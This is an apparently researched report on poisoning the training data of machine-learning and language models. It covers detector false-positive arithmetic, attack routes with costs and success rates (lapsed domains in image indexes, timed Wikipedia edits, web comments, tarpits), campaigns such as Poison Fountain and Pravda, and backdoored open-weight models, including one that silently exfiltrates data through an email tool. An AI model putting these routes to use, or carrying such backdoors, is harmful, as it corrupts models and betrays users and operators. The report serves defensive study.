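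Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE failed on the hidden preferences too. After cleaning with spectral signatures, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the attacker's target in 36–78% of answers. This is weak evidence against the methods, because they look for an unusual minority and the training sets consisted entirely of poison. The researchers also took the representations from a separate text model instead of one trained on the suspect data. Spectral signatures are also used on training data for programming assistants. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks in this setting succeeded every time with only 1% poison.

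The best recent figures are for datasets that pair images with text. In tests on 19 poisoned datasets, *TraceGuard* (2026) reports an average recall of 98.4%, never falling below 90%, and a false positive rate of 5.4%. Three competing filters had average recalls between 7% and 47%, and the best of them wrongly flagged 23% of clean records. The tests covered many different attacks, which makes the result more convincing, but they didn't include an attacker who had studied TraceGuard.

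### When nearly every flagged record is clean

Even a detector with high recall is hard to use when poison is very rare. Suppose a pool of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags about 248 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so only about 1 in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned.

Most published trials contain far more poison, so a larger share of the detector's flags are correct. In SAGE's trial on CIFAR-10, 1% of the images were poisoned, and about half of the images it removed were poisoned. With the same recall and false positive rate in the pool of 100 million documents, it would flag thousands of clean documents for every poisoned one it flagged. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.00025%, or one clean document in 400,000. Measuring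 a rate that low takes millions of clean test records.

Many evaluations don't report the figures an operator would need for this calculation. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 evaluations of defences for a related problem, poisoned documents that a language model looks up when it answers a question. Twelve gave no false positive rate for the threshold the defence used. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. One detector missed no poison until a simple change to the length of the poisoned passages moved their scores below its fixed threshold. It then missed 98.6% of the poison, though it still had an AUROC of 0.953. With the threshold reset to flag 5% of clean passages, it missed 32%.

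Reviewing a million flagged documents by hand would take one person about eight years of full-time work at a minute each, and that person might still miss clean-label poison. A second detector with the same accuracy would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. It would cut the million clean documents to 10,000 and leave 245 poisoned ones, so about 1 in 42 of the remaining documents would be poisoned. But two detectors that look for unusual text are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

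The operator can also discard everything the detector flags. This is often acceptable for an open web crawl, because it removes only 1% of the pool, and quality filters such as FineWeb's already remove more than nine-tenths of a raw crawl. At 99% recall, two or three of 250 poisoned documents would remain, and in Souly and colleagues' experiments even 100 weren't enough for the gibberish backdoor. Recall of 60% would reduce 250 documents to 100. Discarding can therefore work even though almost every discarded document is clean. The attacker can respond by posting more documents or by writing ones that the detector misses. If the attacker posted 25,000, 250 would remain at 99% recall.

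The bigger problem is that false positives aren't spread evenly. A detector that looks for unusual records will flag rare dialects, specialist manuals and records of patients with uncommon diseases more often than typical data. Suppose 100,000 of the 100 million documents are in a minority language and the detector flags half of them. This adds only 0.05 percentage points to the overall false positive rate, but deleting the flagged documents removes half of the model's training text in that language. An operator who checks the false positive rate separately for each language, subject or patient group can see this loss before deleting anything.

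In a hospital pool, flagged records are easier to review, and discarding them is harder to justify. If a detector flags 1% of 20,000 patient records, staff can read all 200 in a few days. Deleting them unread could remove most of the patients with a rare condition, and no substitute data exists for those patients.

Another option is to alter suspect records and keep them. In *Mendata* (2023), Huang, Gong and Reiter presented a method of the same name that makes small changes to suspect images so that, as a group, they resemble a trusted set. The changes are meant to overwhelm the attacker's while preserving what the images show. Unlike the five defences that Zeng and colleagues tested, the method tolerates a small amount of poison in the trusted set. However, Huang and colleagues developed it only for images, and few hospitals would accept a method that changed their patients' test results.

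Counting flags by source makes a weak detector more useful. If all 250 poisoned documents come from one website with 1,000 pages, the detector flags about 255 of its pages, compared with about ten on a clean site of the same size. The operator can then examine one site instead of a million documents. If the attacker spreads the poison over 250 such sites, each has about 11 flagged pages instead of ten, which is too small a difference to stand out. Some honest sites will also have many flags because they use an unusual language or format, so a high count is a reason to inspect a source before deciding whether to remove it.

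## Measurements of who can write to real training pools

Discarding everything a detector flags may be enough against 250 poisoned documents but not against 25,000, so an operator also needs to know how many records an attacker can place in the pool. In most of the experiments above, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether somebody with little money and no inside knowledge could do the same. They found two ways to do it, through datasets that consist of web addresses and through snapshots of Wikipedia.

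### Lapsed domains

Because of copyright, privacy and storage costs, the maintainers of many image datasets publish only an index of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. LAION-5B is an index of this kind, covering over five billion images. A user may therefore receive a different image from the one the maintainer saw when compiling the index. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this *split-view poisoning*.

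Domain names are leased, so when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what the site returns. The new owner controls the images on that domain but not their captions, which stay fixed in the index.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and counted the images on lapsed domains that a registrar was offering for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). They put the share available for $1,000 at 0.02% to 0.79%, depending on the dataset. The paper's updated table has somewhat lower minimum figures, from 0.01% to 0.61%. The table below uses the updated figures and multiplies them by the size of each dataset.

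| Dataset | Released | Images on lapsed domains | Share available for $1,000 | Number of images | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 | 15 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 | 7 |

Older datasets generally have a larger share of images for sale because more of their domains have lapsed, but the same money buys far more images in newer datasets because they are bigger. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion, as in some experiments on language models, the large recent datasets are the most exposed. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, after nearly a year of collection, an attacker could have bought 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

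Buying a domain affects only people who download the images afterwards. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought, for each dataset, six lapsed domains that had hosted its images, returned an error to every request and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and at least half of its requests were for those images. By this strict measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

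They also tested whether control over images alone is enough to do harm. In a local copy of LAION-400M, they picked captions that mentioned a certain object and whose images were hosted on domains for sale, then replaced 1,000 of those images (0.00025% of the dataset) with one unrelated picture. They did this for ten objects, choosing domains that would have cost at most $1,000 in total. A model trained on the altered copy to match images with text gave the picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases.

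Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. They searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains where both the owner and the images had changed, and the only match was a domain reseller that answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they inspected a few thousand of the more than four million domains with changed images, so they could have missed a small attack.

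### Hashes and their cost

The defence against split-view poisoning is a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code. The maintainer publishes the hash of each original image, and the user's software discards any download whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, maintainers added hashes to six datasets: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that sent about three-quarters of the requests they logged.

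The check stops this attack completely, but it also discards images that have merely been resized or recompressed. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those still matched their hashes, so requiring a match would discard most of the images still available. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION made its hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

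Adoption has been uneven since then. MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release, had no hashes. In August 2024 LAION replaced LAION-5B with a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. The purpose was to remove 2,236 links to suspected images of child abuse, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). This was unrelated to the problem of lapsed domains.

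Users also have to check the hashes. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes sampling 10,000 images from a filtered LAION release and confirming that each address had a valid format and that the server responded, but it mentions no hashes. An address on a lapsed domain with a new owner would pass both tests. One study can't show what most users do, but anyone who relies on these two tests alone is still exposed.

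### Snapshots of Wikipedia

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site and publishes regular snapshots instead. Software copies the articles in a fixed order over most of a day, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article and edit the article just before. Moderators may undo the edit minutes later, but the snapshot will still contain it. Carlini and colleagues call this *frontrunning*.

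"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" uses public records, without making any edits, to estimate how often an attacker could get malicious text into a Wikipedia snapshot by editing articles shortly before they are copied. For most articles, an attacker could predict the time of copying to within about half an hour. In 18 months of edit history, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker's edit fails if it comes after the article is copied, or so early that a moderator removes it first. If attackers timed their edits to best balance these two risks, an estimated 6.5% of their edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot.

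The 6.5% figure is the chance that a single edit to an average article gets into a snapshot. It would equal the poisoned share of the encyclopedia only if the attacker edited every article, which Carlini and colleagues expect rate limits and bans to prevent. At that rate, getting 250 altered articles into a snapshot would take about 3,850 edits. They consider the estimate conservative, partly because it is based on only one attempt per article.

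Of the 35 other languages examined, 22 were more exposed than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict. Models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia because less other text is available.

The danger to a pool depends on how much of it comes from Wikipedia. The English edition supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of The Pile. In Dolma 3, a recent public corpus, Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of documents, according to Graf and colleagues. If an attacker edited every one of those documents and 6.5% of the edits succeeded, they would poison about 0.004% of the corpus. Giving Wikipedia a higher blending weight would raise its share of training.

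Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to Wikipedia's snapshots. If the software copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could no longer time an edit, and moderators would catch about 89.5% of malicious edits before the copy. Alternatively, Wikipedia could delay releasing each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Extending review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors remove from 50% to 90%. Both defences are weaker against an attacker who keeps restoring the edits from new accounts.

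Researchers at Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the snapshots. Without such a change, an operator could still get much of its benefit by using an older snapshot and deleting passages that editors have since reverted.

Delay helps only if somebody is watching the pages. An attacker doesn't need to time an edit on a site without active moderators. The programmer Simon Willison describes AI agents that began posting test edits and lists of links on open wikis, including a dormant one for German developers, in May 2026.

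Sites where the public can publish are also a prominent part of web crawls. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists the blog host Blogspot and the wiki host Fandom among the most frequent domains in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many language models train on. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media.

### Comments on other people's pages

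For most of the web, there is no trusted original to compare a page with and no moderator who checks it. Graf and colleagues, whose experiments on brand preferences appeared earlier, estimated how often an attacker could get a comment into a training corpus by posting on ordinary websites. Their attacker doesn't know which pages the operator will use. The probability for a randomly chosen page has three factors:

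P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

P(included) = 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

For the first factor, they found signs of comment software on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl. WordPress accounted for most of these pages.

The researchers estimated the second factor by simulation, because posting poison on real sites could have harmed their users. In stored copies of the pages, they replaced existing comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the program that Dolma 3's developers used to extract the main text and discard menus and other surrounding elements. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. In a separate test on their own WordPress installation, they confirmed that a posted comment appears in the page a crawler receives.

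The third factor combines three filters from Dolma 3. Rules on things such as length, repetition and blocked addresses passed 28.8% of the pages. A language filter passed 40.4% of those as English, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Overall, 5.5% of the pages passed all three filters.

These filters judge the whole page, so most rejections have little to do with the comment. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with poisoned ones. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the comments didn't survive significantly more often. Attackers seem to gain little from rewriting the text, and operators can't expect these filters to single out the poison.

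If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250/0.0013) to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, the number used to plant the gibberish backdoor. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, and could avoid most of the failed attempts by searching for pages that have one.

Other assumptions make the estimate too favourable to the attacker. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) had a form that accepted posts without an account. An attacker who used only those forms would have to try over 800,000 pages. The simulation also leaves out spam filters and moderators on live sites and assumes that the crawler visits the page after the comment appears. Other operators' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

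The documents in the gibberish experiment were also far longer than comments, averaging 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. The brand experiments are a closer guide. A shift of 3 percentage points in a small pretrained model took about 26,000 poisoned tokens. At 50 tokens per comment, an attacker would have to post about 13,000 comments for the required 520 to survive. Shifts of 18 points or more took about 2.5 million tokens, or well over a million posted comments. Much of the shift then disappeared during instruction tuning.

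Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would outnumber all the Wikipedia articles in Dolma 3. Reaching that share would require the attacker to try every page in the crawl. A campaign of a few thousand comments is more plausible, and an operator could block it by removing comments before extracting the text, though this would also remove genuine discussions.

### Why advertisements fail

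Advertising networks also let outsiders place content on many sites without each owner's approval, but this route failed at the second stage. Common Crawl stores a page as the server sends it, before the scripts that load advertisements run. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in the archive. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser. Most slots then filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another website, whose contents browsers keep separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself. The text that the researchers inspected consisted of topic suggestions from Google and stray pieces of code, and none of it came from an advertiser.

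### Pages on the attacker's own site

Text published on a website enters Common Crawl only if its crawler collects it. Zhang and colleagues, who ran Poison Fountain's output through public filters, also checked whether such material reaches Common Crawl. They found eight public addresses that Reddit users had identified as serving generated text to crawlers, as part of the campaigns described in the next section. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of these addresses and no generated text from the other five.

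Five sites failed for ordinary reasons. One blocked AI crawlers, another assembled its text in the visitor's browser, and a third returned only "too many requests" errors to Common Crawl. A fourth served normal blog pages, and a fifth, which passed on Poison Fountain's output, wasn't in the archive. The tools' developers ran all three successful sites, so an unknown site might do worse.

Most of the stored documents (495) came from a *tarpit*, a site that generates endless linked pages to waste crawlers' time. Two 2025 crawls had stored 36 of the tarpit's pages, and Zhang and colleagues found one of these in the data from those crawls in FineWeb, a public training corpus. Their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters passed 3.0% of the tarpit's archived pages, which predicts about one page in 36. A single page is weak evidence, but researchers can rarely compare an estimate of survival with a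 real corpus.

If 3.0% of pages pass the filters, a site owner would need Common Crawl to store about 8,300 pages for 250 to remain. At another of the three sites, 69% of pages passed the same filters, and at that rate about 360 would be enough. However, the pages would all come from one domain, so an operator who noticed the problem could remove them together.

### Contributors, vendors and annotators

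In a closed group, each member's share of the pool limits how much of the data that member can poison. It is harder to know how many people within a hospital or bank can alter its records before they reach the pool. None of the studies above counted these people, and an operator would have to ask each member for the number.

At least one data supplier has altered a dataset before releasing it. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, publishes files of its users' posts that researchers and AI developers download. In August 2025, a user examined the files for three of the sites and found that each site's files contained a fabricated question and answer that had never appeared on the live site. The user's report, *fabricated data in posts xml for multiple all data dumps*, quotes one of these posts, which recommends an architecture for a nonexistent version of a database program.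 Others found similar pairs in the files for further sites. The same discussion quotes the company's reply that it had added the posts deliberately to discourage reuse and expected users to notice them.

Two posts per site are unlikely to affect a model, and anyone can filter them out by their unusually high ID numbers. The case matters because a hash proves only that a file is the one the supplier released, so it cannot reveal false records that the supplier itself added. According to Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), a volunteer copy of the data, the company has also quietly replaced its official hashes after updating files. An operator who kept the older hashes could detect such a replacement.

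The closest evidence on annotators comes from public ratings. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* examined sites where anyone can vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, and found them potentially vulnerable to manipulation if they lack defences such as bot protection. The votes in that study rank finished models, but an operator who trains on open public ratings might face a similar problem. The result is weak evidence about paid annotators, whose employer knows who they are and can compare their labels. None of the studies in this section measured how many labels a dishonest paid annotator could change before anyone noticed.

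### Hosting sites and insiders

A dataset can also change in storage. Reese and colleagues describe work by the security company Wiz, whose researchers got into other customers' private files on an AI platform run by the software company SAP. The researchers found similar weaknesses at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and gained unauthorised access to public and private models there. An intruder with such access could alter what other people download. These findings concern models more than training data, and Reese and colleagues don't estimate how often such weaknesses occur.

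Outsiders sometimes obtain an insider's privileges. Stack Exchange reported that in May 2019 an unrecognised account gained moderator and developer access to every site in its network. Community members noticed, and the company suspended the account. If a training pool included such a site, the intrusion would be an attack on the pool operator's supplier, which the operator's own access controls and logs would not cover.

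The evidence on employees consists of individual cases. Most of the cases Reese and colleagues list are alleged thefts, including thefts of code for Tesla's driving system and hundreds of thousands of pages of source code from Yahoo. These show that employees can reach valuable files, but copying a file doesn't require permission to change it. In the case closest to poisoning, an intern at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by manipulating code. If the allegation is true, the intern had the kind of access that Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors require. Reese and colleagues give no figures for how many employees have such access or how often they misuse it.

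## Recorded cases and surveys of practitioners

The strength of the evidence varies across public cases of poisoning. In some, people produced poisoned data and tried to get it into training sets, but nobody knows whether they succeeded. In others, researchers found poisoned data in a corpus. Proving that a model changed as a result is harder, because models also give false answers for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

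Lists of real-world poisoning cases often include research experiments. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four prominent real-world cases. Two are research experiments described earlier, by Carlini and colleagues on Wikipedia and LAION and by Jagielski and colleagues on warfarin doses, and neither poisoned a system in use. The other two, Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the pro-Russian Pravda network, involve people who weren't researchers.

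| Case | Strongest evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Hostile users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016 | Changed output, though perhaps not through learning |
| Spammers' false reports to Gmail, 2017–2018 | Attempts |
| Altered ransomware files on a virus-sharing site, 2020 | Misleading records in a shared collection |
| Nightshade, a tool that alters artists' images, since 2024 | Attempts |
| Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed faulty code to crawlers, 2026 | Attempts, and text from similar tools in Common Crawl |
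| Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites | Text in Common Crawl, and similar passages that an open model can reproduce |

### Systems that learn from the public

Stern and colleagues attacked a spam filter in a laboratory in 2004, and spammers have since tried to poison one in use, Gmail's, which learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or legitimate. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported large amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers acted as dishonest annotators, using accounts they controlled to mislabel their own mail. Bursztein's account is good evidence of the attempts, but it doesn't show that the filter became less accurate.

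A case from 2020 resembles NIST's example of malware files that anyone can submit. Analysts at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family, according to a catalogue of attacks kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Somebody had used a code-rewriting program to turn one ransomware file into many variants, then uploaded them to a virus-sharing site. Some variants no longer ran, but antivirus engines still labelled them as ransomware. A detector trained on these variants would learn to flag harmless files. The uploader's identity and motive are unknown, as is whether any detector was affected.

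Among the recorded cases, Tay's behaviour changed most visibly. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Hershkovitz treats the case as a demonstration that users can quickly redirect a model. However, users could also tell Tay to repeat whatever they wrote, which requires no learning. Without Microsoft's internal records, outsiders can't tell how many of the offensive posts came from poisoned training.

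### Artists and campaigners

Many people who now try to poison models do so openly. Researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade in January 2024 for artists who object to companies training on their work without permission. The tool makes small changes to an image so that a model trained on it learns something wrong, such as drawing a cat when asked for a dog. The caption still fits what a person sees, so this is clean-label poisoning. In the developers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt an image generator's response to a chosen prompt.

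People downloaded Nightshade about 250,000 times in its first five days. Downloads are a poor measure of how many altered images have entered training sets, and no developer of an image generator seems to have reported any damage. In 2025 another group of researchers presented a countermeasure, LightShed, which recognised Nightshade's changes in nearly all their test images and could largely remove them.

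Poison Fountain has a broader aim. Its organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and say they want to damage it. The project started in January 2026 and asks website owners to hide links in their pages, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. Crawlers that follow the links receive a practically endless supply of faulty material, including code with logic errors. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, cites The Register's report that five people are involved, some of whom work for major American AI companies, but this rests on an anonymous organiser's word. If it is true, some of them may have far better access to training data than a website owner has, though the project itself uses only public web pages.

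Red Hot Cyber traces the idea to a study Anthropic published in October 2025, in which Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. That result gives the campaign limited support, because Poison Fountain aims at general degradation rather than a backdoor, and general degradation depends on the poison rate. A few hundred documents would probably not degrade a model noticeably.

Zhang and colleagues found text from similar tools in Common Crawl in the first half of 2026, but none from the one site they checked that relayed Poison Fountain's output. When Poison Fountain launched, Landymore noted that nobody knew how many site owners would take part or how easily AI companies could filter out the material. The filtering experiments have since partly answered the second question, but there seems to be no public count of participating sites.

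By August 2026, the campaign was part of a wider movement. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group on AI poisoning that began in January and had 46,000 followers. Members posted that US President Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June, after a bite from the vice president. For a while, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary presented the death as fact when people asked whether Trump was dead. AdNews writes that the language model had absorbed the posts. Search summaries normally draw on pages that the search engine has just found, so the model probably received the posts as search results and was not trained on them.

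A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company had taken no action against the group because its content was clearly satire. Reddit therefore won't remove these posts before a crawler collects them. The crawler's operator can exclude the whole group, but that doesn't remove copies of the same claims elsewhere.

Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the groups were doing much the same as companies that post material to influence what AI models write about their brands, which marketers call AI engine optimisation. Graf and colleagues studied the same behaviour in their experiments on brand preferences. Lists of attacks rarely include marketing, so they may leave out the people with the steadiest budgets for influencing models.

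TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial chatbots are hard to poison because their developers filter and review data, and that systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies may be more attractive targets. The datasets behind those systems are narrower and often pass through fewer checks. But a Reddit user can't add records to a bank's client data, so the campaigners have the least access to the datasets where a given number of poisoned records would do the most harm.

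### The Pravda network: training or live search

Pravda, the largest known campaign, may not be aimed at training at all. It is a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of them are Russian-language sites with domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. Pulse-Z reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, counted up to 23,000 new articles a day in May 2025, compared with about 6,000 a day in 2024.

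Few people read the network's sites. The Decoder, a news site about AI, cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suggested that the network was trying to influence chatbots rather than people, a tactic now known as *LLM grooming*. The small readership fits this explanation, but it would also fit an attempt to fill search results, or a contractor paid per article.

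In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes a NewsGuard passage about "retrieved data", which means pages that a chatbot looks up while composing an answer. Meduza's headline, like many others, attributed the result to poisoned training data instead.

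It matters to a data operator whether a chatbot found a claim through search or learned it in training. If the chatbot is repeating a page it has just found, its parameters haven't changed, and its developer can stop the problem by blocking the site in search. A model that learned the claim in training may repeat it with search turned off, and so may other models trained on the same pool.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found much less disinformation than NewsGuard did. From Manchester and Bern, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. According to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The article's writer also tried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both rejected the claims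 and linked to fact-checkers.

The two studies used different questions and a different mix of chatbots, so the gap between 33% and 5% doesn't show that either is wrong. NewsGuard chose stories the network was known to have spread, and its usual method includes prompts from a user who wants help spreading the claim. Developers may also have corrected the best-known examples after NewsGuard published its report.

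Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found to *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little. Searches on these topics return the disinformation because little else is available. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, distinguishes this unintended exposure from deliberate grooming, but notes that some false stories circulate so widely among fringe sites that they appear in search results anyway.

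Data voids could also matter in training, because they contain little clean text to dilute a false claim. Many developers remove near-identical pages before training, which would help a great deal against a network that republishes the same text. Alyukov and colleagues' findings are evidence against successful large-scale manipulation, but they don't rule out that models learn some false claims from voids in their training data.

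Timing can sometimes show whether a chatbot got a false claim from its training data or from live search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Leading chatbots repeated the invented ranking within 24 hours. Despite the title, they almost certainly found it through live search, because developers don't collect a page, train a new model on it and release the model in a day. Timing is less useful for NewsGuard's stories, some of which were nearly three years old. A better test would ask the models the same questions with search turned off, and include models whose training data predates the stories.

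DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that such material reaches training. DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank Atlantic Council, audited Common Crawl and found material from the Pravda network, the Russian state broadcaster RT and Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. In some cases, the researchers also got a major open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to reproduce such content almost word for word.

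Near-verbatim reproduction without search is hard to explain unless the model trained on the text or on a copy of it. It doesn't prove that the model trained on Pravda's own pages, because the network copies its articles from elsewhere and the model may have trained on the originals. Nor does it show that the model would repeat the claims in answer to an ordinary question, since a model can complete a memorised passage and still call the claim false when asked about it. Testing whether the material changed the model's answers would require a comparison with a similar model trained without it, as Graf and colleagues did for brands.

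DFRLab also writes that full retraining is the only remedy once harmful content is in a model. That is too strong, since further training weakened some backdoors and brand preferences in the experiments described earlier. Correcting known false claims is also much easier than removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

### Demonstrations on open-weight models

In July 2026 several outlets reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security specialist, had poisoned an open-weight model as a demonstration, in about an hour and for less than $100. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) presents this as a sign of how easily somebody could compromise such systems without detection. *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026) describes Paxton-Fear as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at Semgrep, which sells code-checking tools.

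Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта*, reports that Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned a model to write code in a different style, which it kept using even when she told it to stop. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. The model wrote the flawed code in response to new requests and in subject areas that the examples didn't cover. She found larger models easier to change than smaller ones.

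Paxton-Fear used ten examples, far fewer than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed to poison GPT-3.5, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Paxton-Fear controlled the whole fine-tuning run, including the learning rate, and the published accounts mention no clean examples mixed in with the poisoned ones. The demonstration therefore shows what someone who already has the model can do to it, but doesn't show whether someone who only contributes data to a pool could do the same.

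Antipov also describes an earlier demonstration by David Kaplan, head of AI security at the company Origin. Kaplan's model behaved normally until it worked on drug development, when it quietly sent data out through an email tool. The trigger was a subject rather than a fixed phrase, so a search for strange strings in the training data wouldn't have found it.

The importance of either demonstration depends on whether anybody would install the altered model. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that a hostile fine-tune has a different hash, so users can avoid it by checking that they have the original release. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post whose writers trained a few hundred backdoored models, argues that people would be unlikely to put a model into production after such a cheap and crude attack. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer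 Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) raises a different concern, that a buyer has no reliable tool for telling whether the original release was clean. A hash can't show this, just as it can't reveal false records in a dataset that a supplier altered before publishing it.

Rapid7, a security company, traced a suspicious account on Hugging Face whose model files installed remote-control software when opened. The attack used conventional malware and didn't require poisoned training data, but it shows that attackers already use the site to reach people who download models. An operator who uses an altered model from the site to generate or rewrite training text could add poisoned text to a blend even if every contributor is honest.

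### What practitioners report

Surveys could in principle uncover cases that never reach the news. In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft published interviews with 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. Asked which attack would affect them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, the most common answer. These answers reflect concern and don't show whether any organisation had been attacked. Twenty-five of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The interviews predate today's chatbots and are mainly of historical interest.

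Kathrin Grosse and colleagues asked about actual incidents in a survey of 139 practitioners, first released in 2022. Some had encountered attacks on deployed systems. Respondents' reasons for concern about particular attacks included unreliable decisions, leaked business information and bias in models. In a later survey of 271 practitioners, presented in 2024, Grosse and colleagues compared researchers' assumptions with how companies use AI, including the data and models they take from outside. All six types of attack they considered, including poisoning, were possible in some companies, but researchers often assumed attackers had more access than they usually have in practice.

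Polls by companies that sell security products give much higher numbers. IO, a British company that sells compliance software, reported in 2025 that 26% of about 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the previous year. Many of them probably counted other things, such as a chatbot's wrong answer, an accidental data error or a malicious download. Otherwise, hundreds of organisations would have found an attack that experts with the full training data often miss.

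A survey answer works like a detector, with its own recall and false positive rate:

share reporting an attack = p·r + (1 − p)·f

Here p is the share of organisations that were actually poisoned, r is the share of those that know and say so, and f is the share of unpoisoned organisations that report an attack by mistake. Suppose p is 2%. If half of the victims report the attack and a quarter of the other organisations report one by mistake, the survey result is 25.5%. If only one victim in 20 knows and reports it, and no other organisation makes a mistake, the result is 0.1%. None of these surveys measured r or f, so their results can't establish the true rate. Small samples add further uncertainty. Even if every victim knew, a random sample of 139 without a single case would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

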